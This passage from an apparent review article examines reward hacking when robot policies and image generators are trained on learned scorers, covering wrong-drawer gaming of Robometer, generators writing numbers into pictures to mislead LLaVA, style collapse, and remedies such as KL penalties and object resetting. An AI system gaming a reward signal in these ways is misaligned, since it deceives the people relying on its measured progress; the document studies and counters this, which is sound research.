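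Their remedy leaves the scorer as it is and rewrites the instruction it receives. A second VLM sees a labelled demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and several clips that the scorer misjudged. It then proposes a new instruction $p$, which replaces the old one if it raises

$$\widehat{O}(p)=\text{TNR}(p)+0.01\cdot\text{TPR}(p).$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the scorer correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The weight of 0.01 on TPR makes avoiding false positives count for far more than recognising successes. It also means that an instruction under which the scorer always answers 0 gets 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that reaches such an instruction rarely improves on it. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran ten separate searches of 100 proposals each for every task and kept the best instruction.

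For Assemble-Nut, the original instruction to the scorer was only that the robot should pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The new one described both objects by colour and shape. It also required the scorer to check whether the nut was fully seated with no visible gap, and to ignore partial placements.

| Task | False positives, before → after | True positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
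| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

The scorer had the opposite problem on Stick-Pull, in which the robot pulls a box with a stick. With the original instruction, it gave every clip a 0, whether or not the robot had finished the task. Its false positive rate was zero, but its rewards would have taught a policy nothing. The instruction that fixed this calls the blue stick red, apparently because the stick looks red to the VLM when it is next to the gripper. A person writing the instruction by hand would be unlikely to think of that. Wording also affects other scorers, and *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) is about robot scorers that change their reward when someone paraphrases the task.

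The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look because the search chose each instruction using these same clips. The clips also all come from successful demonstrations, so they contain none of the odd failures a policy might discover. The training results are better evidence. On Meta-World, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. When a real robot was trained to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-built success check. Fewer false positives led to better policies here, as they did in the games and navigation tasks of Huang and colleagues.

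Gumbsch and colleagues also tried RoboCLIP, an older scorer that compares a video of the attempt with a video of a demonstration. It turns each video into a vector and uses their product as the reward. For successful demonstrations of the same task, the rewards differed by up to a factor of a thousand, so the team had to rescale them before training. Neither RoboCLIP nor RoboReward led to any meaningful success on the four Meta-World tasks. Success rates alone don't show whether the policies gamed these two scorers or learned nothing from them.

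### Runs in which success kept pace

Some of the earliest experiments went much better. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues trained their simulated humanoid with plain CLIP cosine similarity as the reward. For each of eight poses, they took the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, and one author judged 100 of its attempts.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
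| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

The five perfect results are more informative because the policies were chosen for having the highest CLIP reward. If the humanoid had learned to raise that reward with poses that looked wrong to a person, this method would have selected those poses. For these five tasks, raising the CLIP reward evidently did not make the poses worse, at least up to the end of training.

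The failures are harder to interpret. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the humanoid may be unable to stand on one leg in the simulator because its feet are round. They also think CLIP cannot properly distinguish crossed arms, or hands on hips, from ordinary standing. If ordinary standing earns nearly the full reward, the policy might learn only to stand normally, which would be a mild form of gaming. Or the difference in reward between the poses might be too small to learn from, and the failure would be signal-limited.

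The method's success depended on details unrelated to kneeling. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. The size of CLIP mattered even more. The three smaller versions never produced a kneeling humanoid, while the largest did so every time. Rocamonde and colleagues also compared the scores with human labels on a fixed set of images. Agreement improved smoothly with model size, so they could not have used it to predict the size at which training would start to work.

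Rocamonde and colleagues left testing the scorer under stronger optimisation to future work. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, looked for gaming more directly. They trained agents to find an object, lift it or put it next to another one in a simulated house, and to open a given app on an emulated Android phone. The agents learned only from CLIP's reward, but the team also recorded the true reward throughout training.

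CLIP's reward and the true reward rose together, with a steady gap between them because CLIP made mistakes. Baumli and colleagues sensibly limit this finding to their training budget, since a run that stops before true reward peaks looks the same as one in which it never peaks.

Several features of the experiment besides the length of training may have helped, including the choice of tasks. An open app fills the screen, so a picture is unlikely to look right if the task is undone. In the finding task, the agent succeeds by getting as close as possible to the object, so it is correct to reward proximity, though the same reward would be wrong for a robot that has to grasp the object. The choice of tasks can't be the whole explanation, however, because the lifting and placing tasks require more than getting close.

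The reward itself was also different. Baumli and colleagues did not use CLIP's similarity directly but compared the goal $l$ with other goals $l'$ from the same environment:

$$p_{o,l}=\frac{\exp(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau)}.$$

Here $f(o)$ is the vector for the image, $g(l)$ is the vector for the goal sentence, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly small differences count. An image that resembles every goal equally gets a low $p$ for each. The agent received a reward of 1 if $p$ exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, with no partial reward for looking slightly more like the goal. The attempt ended once the agent received a reward of 1, so it could not stay in a good position and keep collecting rewards.

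A single agent also had to pursue many different goals, and a trick that works for one may not work for the rest. But Baumli and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so any of them could be the reason. A yes-or-no reward is not enough by itself, since the Assemble-Nut scorer also gave one.

### When success and the wrong drawer rise together

Researchers who look for a fall in true success can miss reward gaming. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Unlike the policies of Schroeder and colleagues, theirs could already do the task some of the time, opening the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed at the task but opened the upper drawer further. They call this a wrong-object failure and counted it separately, using the simulator's record of each drawer's position.

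They trained the policy on several rewards and tested each resulting policy from 512 starting situations. The simulator's measure of task completion served as a comparison. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals of about 3 to 5 points on either side.

| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
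| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer, part of the increase in score came from attempts that opened the wrong drawer, which is reward gaming. Comparing the score with the success rate would not have revealed this, because both rose. The learned scorers were at fault, since training on the completion measure raised success without making wrong-drawer failures noticeably more common.

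The effect carried over to a real robot arm. In 120 trials, the untrained policy opened the correct drawer 10.8% of the time and the wrong one 8.3% of the time. The policies trained on Robometer in simulation opened the correct drawer 17.5% of the time and the wrong one 24.2% of the time. Those trained on the completion measure opened the correct drawer 20.0% of the time and the wrong one 10.0% of the time.

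Testing Robometer on the policy's attempts beforehand would not have raised much suspicion, because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. Most failures were easy to recognise because the robot achieved very little. When the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Even when Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

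Luo and colleagues explain the double increase with a known result about training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. The best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\tau$ a complete attempt and $r(\tau)$ its score. Each attempt's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. With a large $\beta$, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of all attempts.

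Before training, successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt had its group's average score and $\beta$ were 0.5, success would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. In the experiment, they rose to 27% and 25%. The close match depends on the choice of $\beta$, so it should not count for much. But the calculation does show how a scorer that gives the right drawer higher scores can still make wrong-drawer failures more common, because those failures only have to score higher than the many attempts in which the robot makes little progress.

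Luo and colleagues gave the explanation a harder test on a second task by making their predictions before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy picked a cube by its position, so the alternative to stacking the right cube was stacking the decoy, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores for taking the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was.

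Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase only when this decoy was in the second position. With the decoy there, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the cubes swapped places, wrong stacks disappeared and success reached 88%. In a third arrangement, the policy trained with both the near-red decoy and an obviously blue one. As predicted, there were no wrong stacks, and success was 84%. The same scorer on the same task thus produced severe gaming or almost none, depending on where the cubes were. This may help explain why Baumli and colleagues and Gumbsch and colleagues got such different results.

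True success can also fall. In another version of the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues left the policy unchanged and trained only a small selector that chose among 24 fixed inputs to it. Under one of the two training algorithms, the selector settled on the highest-scoring inputs. These mostly led to the wrong drawer, and success dropped in both runs. Mild optimisation had made the robot more likely to reach either the right or the wrong drawer by reducing attempts that reached neither, while strong optimisation favoured whichever behaviour scored highest.

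The experiments also bear on two of the possible explanations for Baumli and colleagues' result. Robometer's published recipe ends an attempt as soon as its estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On drawer attempts from the selector experiments, this happened in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes, so ending the attempt gave no protection. Comparing goals did not help either. When Luo and colleagues subtracted the score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer, wrong-drawer failures still ranked above successes. The comparison may work better for goals that look very different, such as a calculator and an email app, than for two drawers in one cabinet.

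Changing the images did help. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the images again for Robometer. An opened upper drawer now appeared as it had at the start, and the average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on this reward raised the policies' success rate by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. On the real robot, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 10.8%. Rendering the images again without resetting the objects did not fix the problem, so the improvement came from the resetting. The method needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can reset individual objects.

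### How newer scorers compare

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the strongest models, and Schroeder and colleagues had an interest in their own scorer doing well. Liang and colleagues provide an outside check in the benchmark that accompanies their survey. They tested 27 scorers, including SOLE-R1, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The robots were running learned policies, so their failures are ones that policies actually produce. Nobody trained a policy on the scores, so it is unknown which of the scorers' errors a policy would exploit.

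The best scorers were good at judging finished attempts. Among attempts at the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete one its highest final score at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. All the scorers were much worse at detecting when a robot undid its own progress. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given the frames of a video in order, it detected 24% of these setbacks, and 74% of the setbacks it reported were real. With two frames at a time, it detected 36%, but only a third of its reports were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had similar difficulties.

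When a setback goes undetected, a policy in training can keep credit for something it has since undone. The general-purpose models often detected when a robot dropped an object, but when it put the object down in the wrong place, they reported a setback hardly more often than elsewhere in the videos. Liang and colleagues suggest that a wrong placement looks like progress unless the scorer checks it against the instruction. Luo and colleagues found much the same weakness with the drawers.

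Blocked views also remain a problem. None of the scorers could indicate that the view showed too little to judge. Most of those that compared two frames at a time still reported progress when the camera showed nothing of the task. Extra cameras helped some scorers considerably. For SOLE-R1 and four versions of another scorer, Robo-Dopamine, a poor main view plus two other cameras gave better results than a good main view alone. With several cameras, a policy would have to hide its failure from all of them.

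Robometer was among the better scorers on videos chosen to test for false credit, which included robots that handled the wrong object or made the motions of the task without any effect. It gave few of these failures a final score typical of a completed attempt. Yet using its scores in training nearly tripled the rate of wrong-drawer failures on a real robot.

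## What happened when image and video generators were tuned on learned scorers?

People, unlike simulators, can judge whether a picture of a raccoon washing dishes is good. But most experiments with image generators relied on other trained models instead of people, so their results need more interpretation than the robot results.

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time, often over about 50 steps, until a picture remains. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each step as an action and gave a reward only for the finished picture. Their method, DDPO, follows the gradient

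$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big],$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ the picture with $t$ steps still to go, $x_0$ the finished picture and $r$ its score. The steps that led to a high-scoring picture become more likely. DDPO needs nothing from the scorer except a number. DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, also uses the scorer's internal workings. It calculates how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then passes that information back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. On the LAION aesthetic predictor, this raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

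### What the generators learned to draw

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. One of their rewards used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe each picture in a sentence. A second model then measured how well the description covered the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, and after training, the pictures matched them much better. Stable Diffusion had never managed to draw a dolphin riding a bike before training, but it learned to do so because progress on easier prompts carried over.

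Nearly all the pictures also became cartoons, although nobody had requested that style. Black and colleagues suggest this may be because animals doing human activities are usually drawn rather than photographed, or because LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. The change in style would be an effect of the scorer only if the second explanation is correct.

The failure was more obvious on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, where the generator wrote the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The writing evidently led LLaVA to treat the picture as showing six. This is clearly reward gaming, since anyone can count the turtles, but Black and colleagues present it as an example and don't report how often it happened.

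In another run, the reward was the size of the picture as a JPEG file, and the pictures lost all recognisable content and became noise. An ordinary program measures file size, so there was no learned scorer to exploit, and the noise really was hard to compress. The run shows how far this kind of training can move a generator when the reward doesn't limit the change, but it is weak evidence about learned scorers.

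Black and colleagues chose the pictures for their paper by looking through each run and taking the last saved version before the images began to deteriorate. The pictures therefore show what DDPO can do when a person chooses the stopping point. In one comparison, they trained on ImageReward with four prompts and also tracked the LAION aesthetic score. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score had begun to drop within 25,000 scored images, a decline they call significant but not severe. This suggests that the pictures became less attractive, but it doesn't show whether they contained four wolves, because the aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt.

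When Clark and colleagues used plain CLIP similarity as the reward for "a raccoon washing dishes", the CLIP score rose, but the pictures got worse after many steps. A generator they tuned on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score did much better. It almost always drew what this prompt described, while the original Stable Diffusion did so less than half the time. But the tuned generator added detail even when a prompt called for a simple style.

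Clark and colleagues also tried to fool a scorer on purpose. They prompted the generator for a mouse but gave a high reward when an image classifier labelled the picture a cat. The generator learned to draw animals with the shape of a mouse and cat-like textures. Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on texture more than shape. The generator learned to exploit this weakness from the reward alone, and training could exploit a similar weakness in a preference scorer in the same way.

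### When all the pictures look the same

When Clark and colleagues tuned an image generator on the aesthetic predictor, the pictures improved at first and then collapsed into near copies of a single high-scoring image. They tried to prevent this by randomly switching off parts of the predictor during training, but the pictures still collapsed when they switched off 95%. They then added a reward for differences between pictures generated together. This brought back some variety but lowered the aesthetic score, and the pictures became overly stylised.

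Clark and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking. It is a failure, but it can happen even when the scorer makes no errors. Suppose a perfect scorer gives one picture 9.1 and a thousand different pictures 9.0 each. A generator that makes only the first picture gets the highest possible average, and every score it receives is correct. A scorer that rates pictures one at a time cannot reward variety, because variety is a property of a set of pictures.

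The factor of $e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula that Luo and colleagues used for their drawer robot shows how a KL penalty helps. If $\beta=1$, the picture that scored 9.1 becomes only about 1.1 times as likely relative to the others, so the outputs stay varied. If $\beta=0.01$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and nearly every output is the same picture.

A designer can also reward variety directly, at least for one chosen property. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, did this for skin tone. A classifier sorted the people in each batch of pictures into groups $a\in\mathcal{A}$, and the reward was

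$$-\sqrt{\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Big(\hat p_a-\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\Big)^2},$$

where $\hat p_a$ is the share of the batch in group $a$. The reward is highest, at zero, when all groups are equally common. It does nothing for variety in composition or style, and it depends on another learned model to do the sorting.

### With and without a KL penalty

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, ran the same training with and without a KL penalty. Their generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, is a flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model that normally turns noise into a picture without any further randomness. Reinforcement learning has to try alternatives, so they added random noise to each step. The penalty then has a simple form. At each step, the tuned and the original model both predict a next picture, and the KL divergence is

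$$\frac{\|\bar x_\theta-\bar x_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t},$$

the squared difference between the two predictions ($\bar x_\theta$ from the tuned model, $\bar x_{\text{ref}}$ from the original), divided by twice the variance of the added noise. *Flow-DPPO*, a method from 2026, uses a penalty of the same kind, and *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes it as a way to discourage reward hacking and keep the generator from forgetting what it could already do.

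Only one of the three rewards, PickScore, was a learned preference scorer. The other two applied fixed rules. In the object task, an object detector found the objects in the picture, and a rule compared them with the prompt. For counting, the reward was $1-|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, so a picture with three giraffes instead of the requested four earned 0.75. In the text task, the reward fell with each wrong letter on a sign.

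Liu and colleagues then generated pictures for a separate set of prompts and rated them with several scorers, including DeQA, which rates image quality, and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to score pictures.

| Reward | KL penalty | Result on the trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | Objects 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
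| Objects | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

In the object task, both versions reached 0.95, but without the penalty DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and the other scores fell as well. The rule only counts giraffes, so ugly pictures with the right number lost no reward. As with the JPEG reward, the problem was that the reward left something out, although an object detector can also make mistakes.

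With PickScore as the reward and no penalty, the generator collapsed to a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical pictures. Every score in the table still rose, so the scores alone showed no divergence. Liu and colleagues think the quality scores stayed high because PickScore and the other scorers measure similar things. A more basic problem is that all of them rate pictures one at a time, so their average rating doesn't fall when the pictures become alike.

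The penalty prevented the collapse and only slightly reduced the gain in PickScore on the test prompts, from 1.69 to 1.59. However, the penalised run took longer to train, and some prompts still produced reward hacking.

These results bear on whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping, which researchers still dispute. Gao and colleagues found that it did not for language models, and Black and colleagues cite that finding to explain why they chose their model versions by hand. Liu and colleagues reject it for image generators because their penalised runs reached about the same reward as the unpenalised ones and preserved picture quality. Their results support this unless the unpenalised run reached a reward of 0.95 much earlier, while its pictures were still good.

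Clark and colleagues compared early stopping and a KL penalty with a third remedy, which scales down the small set of weights that DRaFT trains and adds to the original generator. Multiplying these weights by a number below 1 moves the generator part of the way back toward the original. For generators trained on HPSv2, this gave better PickScores at a given HPSv2 score than either of the other remedies. Clark and colleagues applied their KL penalty only to the last denoising step, while Liu and colleagues applied theirs throughout, which may be one reason for the different results.

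There is also good evidence that training on the object reward produced real improvement. GenEval, the benchmark behind the object task, supplied both the training reward and the headline result of 95%, so it can't serve as a gold metric. But Liu and colleagues also tested the tuned generator on T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relationships. The score for placing objects correctly relative to each other rose from 0.285 to 0.545, and the score for drawing the right number of objects rose from 0.593 to 0.675. Only the texture score fell, and the drop was small. In a separate test, the generator trained on prompts with two to four objects, and its accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%. Gains this large would be surprising if the generator had only learned to exploit the scorer's errors on the training prompts.

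### One generator, four rewards, eight scorers

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for gaming more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, rather than by diffusion. The four rewards were HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a fine-tuned VLM that judges whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPSv2 and Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and they evaluated its pictures with eight scorers throughout.

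| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, aesthetic | Grounding DINO, ORM |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPSv2, aesthetic, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPSv2, aesthetic, DeQA |

The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another measure of how well a picture fits its prompt) did not improve consistently under any reward. The HPSv2 run was the least stable. Hong and colleagues plot only its first 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse shortly afterwards.

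The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and colours so saturated that they looked unreal. Clark and colleagues had already noticed that HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less photographic when used with DRaFT. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced plain scenes with an object in the middle, which are easy for a detector to handle. Under all four rewards, the pictures contained artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

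The falling scores indicate reward hacking a little less directly than Hong and colleagues claim, because a plain scene with one clear object may deserve a higher match score and a lower beauty score. In that case, the generator has traded one quality for another without exploiting any scoring error. The saturated colours are better evidence, because people are unlikely to consider those pictures improved.

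### Do the scorers reward artifacts?

To test whether the scorers overlook artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair made from the same prompt. People judged that only one picture in each pair had an artifact. In the table's accuracy figures, a tie counts as half right.

| Scorer | Higher score for the clean picture | Tie | Higher score for the flawed picture | Accuracy |
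|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

With 202 pairs, coin flips would give an accuracy between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests. HPSv2 is well within that range. The aesthetic predictor is just below it, so it may slightly favour the flawed pictures. Grounding DINO and ORM each gave both pictures the same score in about seven pairs out of ten. In the remaining pairs, the clean picture usually scored higher.

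Hong and colleagues conclude that the generator exploits this blind spot, but for most of the scorers the table supports a weaker claim. If artifacts leave the score unchanged on average, training does not push the generator to produce more of them or to remove them. In Gupta and Joshi's account, an error is exploitable only if its trigger raises the reward, and here only the aesthetic predictor comes close to rewarding artifacts. Some artifacts might still raise the HPSv2 score while others lower it. An average over fixed pairs would hide this difference, but a generator could learn to produce the artifacts that raise the score.

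The training curves also suggest that artifacts persisted through training without becoming much more common. Hong and colleagues built their own artifact detector and found that its score did not meaningfully improve under any of the rewards, but they don't report that it got much worse. On EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a VLM checks whether pictures are faithful to reality and to the prompt, training on HPSv2 lowered the score only from 0.764 to 0.757 for the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro and from 0.869 to 0.854 for the 7-billion-parameter version. So the original generator probably already drew many of these bent rackets and extra limbs.

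The detector, ArtifactReward, is a VLM prompted to classify whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. Its score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues improved the wording of the question automatically, using examples that the VLM had misclassified, much as Gumbsch and colleagues did for robot tasks. The detector reached 80% accuracy on the pairs. The paper describes no separate test set, so part of that accuracy may come from fitting the wording to the same pictures.

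### A benchmark on which the trained generator did better

Hong and colleagues also tested their generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. A request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, for example, should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rates each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty, which make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the overall score.

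| Generator | Consistency | Realism | Beauty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B, original | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| Janus-Pro 1B, trained on HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| Janus-Pro 7B, original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| Janus-Pro 7B, trained on HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |

The smaller generator improved on every measure, including realism, which should have declined if the generator were reward hacking. Training on the other three rewards also raised its overall score. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that training raised the reward without truly improving the pictures.

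The larger generator fits the diagnosis much better. Its pictures became more beautiful but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt, and the overall score fell slightly. Hong and colleagues write that its results mirror those for the smaller generator. This is true of the effect of adding ArtifactReward, but not of the comparison between HPSv2 training and the original generator.

The difference may arise because the smaller generator started out so poor. A crude reward for attractive pictures may still teach something useful to a generator that often draws badly, while a better generator has less to gain and more room to get worse. The base-policy definition of reward hacking requires the trained policy to end up worse than the one it started from. If GPT-4o's rating is the true reward, the larger generator's run meets this definition and the smaller one's does not.

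Hong and colleagues don't say which saved version of each generator they tested on WISE. If the HPSv2 version came from before the collapse that began shortly after step 1,200, the gain could reflect the early phase of overoptimisation, when real quality still rises with the learned reward. A gain at the end of training would be more surprising, because the other scores had collapsed by then and GPT-4o would have to be rating visibly damaged pictures as more realistic.

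GPT-4o is also a learned model and may share some of HPSv2's bias toward bright colours. Its ratings are stronger evidence than HPSv2's because the generators were not trained to raise them, but they are not human ratings. The pattern was the same on LMM4LMM, a benchmark scored by two fine-tuned judges. HPSv2 training raised the smaller generator's combined score from 0.911 to 0.931 and lowered the larger one's from 0.981 to 0.956.

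The WISE result for the smaller generator therefore counts against part of the diagnosis, because it is good evidence that HPSv2 training had improved that generator at the point where Hong and colleagues tested it. Gaming could still have occurred alongside the improvement, as it did when the drawer robot opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more often. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPSv2, realism on WISE rose further, from 0.452 to 0.576 for the smaller generator and from 0.475 to 0.661 for the larger one, while beauty fell in both. Evidently, some of the beauty gained by training on HPSv2 alone had come from making images less realistic than they could have been.

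### What people preferred

Zhang and colleagues used human raters to study this question. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with a version of DDPO, using 1.5 million prompts from real users. They mixed in some of the generator's original training to keep it from drifting too far. They also trained it with four other methods. ReFL and DRaFT pass the scorer's gradient back into the generator. The reward-weighted method trains on pictures from the original generator and gives more weight to those with high scores. RAFT repeatedly trains on the highest-scoring pictures from the current generator.

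For each of 400 prompts, five raters compared a picture from Zhang and colleagues' generator with one that another generator had made from the same random noise. The scores in the table are for prompts from the same collection as the training prompts.

| Method | ImageReward (trained on) | Aesthetic score | Rank with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
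| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |
| Original generator | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score, but people ranked it fourth of five. Its pictures were overloaded with detail and had a fine, noisy texture. People ranked the reward-weighted method second, though its score was about a third of ReFL's. Scores from the aesthetic predictor, which wasn't used in training, didn't match the human ranking either. RAFT had the second-highest aesthetic score, but people ranked it last.

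This is the clearest conflict between a learned score and human judgement among the image experiments. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, moving from Zhang and colleagues' generator to the ReFL generator raises the proxy reward and lowers human preference. But the two generators come from different training methods, so the comparison doesn't show that people liked ReFL's pictures less as its training went on. ReFL may have improved on the original generator throughout training, but by less than the others did. To find a peak in human preference, raters would have to compare several saved versions from a single run, and here they compared finished generators.

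Parts of the comparison also worked against ReFL. Zhang and colleagues trained every method until its reward stopped rising, except RAFT, which broke down. A method that raises the score quickly may pass its best point long before then, so stopping ReFL earlier might have produced much better pictures. They also implemented the rival methods themselves, and raters compared each rival only with Zhang and colleagues' own generator, so the ranking of the rivals is less certain than the finding that this generator came first.

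Hong and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues suspect ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to gaming because they use the scorer's gradient. This is plausible, since the gradient shows which small changes to the pixels would raise the score, whether or not a person would notice them. But methods that don't use the gradient are not safe either. The DDPO paper found that writing in the images could mislead LLaVA, and Flow-GRPO without a penalty collapsed to a single style.

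ImageReward was still a useful reward. People preferred the pictures from Zhang and colleagues' generator to those from the original 80.3% of the time. Another method using the same scorer produced noisy, overloaded pictures, which suggests that how a method optimises a scorer, and how strongly, can matter as much as the scorer's accuracy.

### From pictures to video

All of these experiments used still pictures. Video gives a generator another way to raise its score. Suppose a scorer built for pictures rates each frame and the reward is the average rating. A video that repeats one excellent frame gets the same reward as that frame alone, while any frame blurred by movement lowers the average, so training could raise the reward by removing movement.

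Liu and colleagues list realism, smoothness and coherence as separate goals for video and expect them to be hard to balance. They suggest rewards based on object detectors or trackers, which would check that objects behave consistently from frame to frame, but add that better reward models are needed. A consistency check alone would not stop a generator from producing frozen videos, because a video with no changes between frames would pass it. The reward would also have to measure whether the video shows the movement the prompt describes.

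## What happened when a language model supplied the reward?

The scorers in the robot and image experiments took pictures as input. A language model can also supply the reward from text alone, in which case it matters greatly who writes the text.

### Messages from a game

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a video game where the player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. On 10% to 20% of its screens, the game prints a short message about what has just happened, such as the death of a monster. The team gave pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked whether it preferred one or neither. They then trained a small network on these choices to score messages, using much the same loss as ImageReward. This network supplied the reward, so the language model took no part in the agents'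 training.

To keep agents from fixating on one kind of event, Klissarov and colleagues made repeated messages worth less:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\begin{cases}r_\phi(m)/N(m)^{\beta} & \text{if } r_\phi(m)\ge\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_\phi(m)$ is the network's output for message $m$, $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward shrinks as a message repeats. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes low rewards, which reduces the noise from the language model's mistakes.

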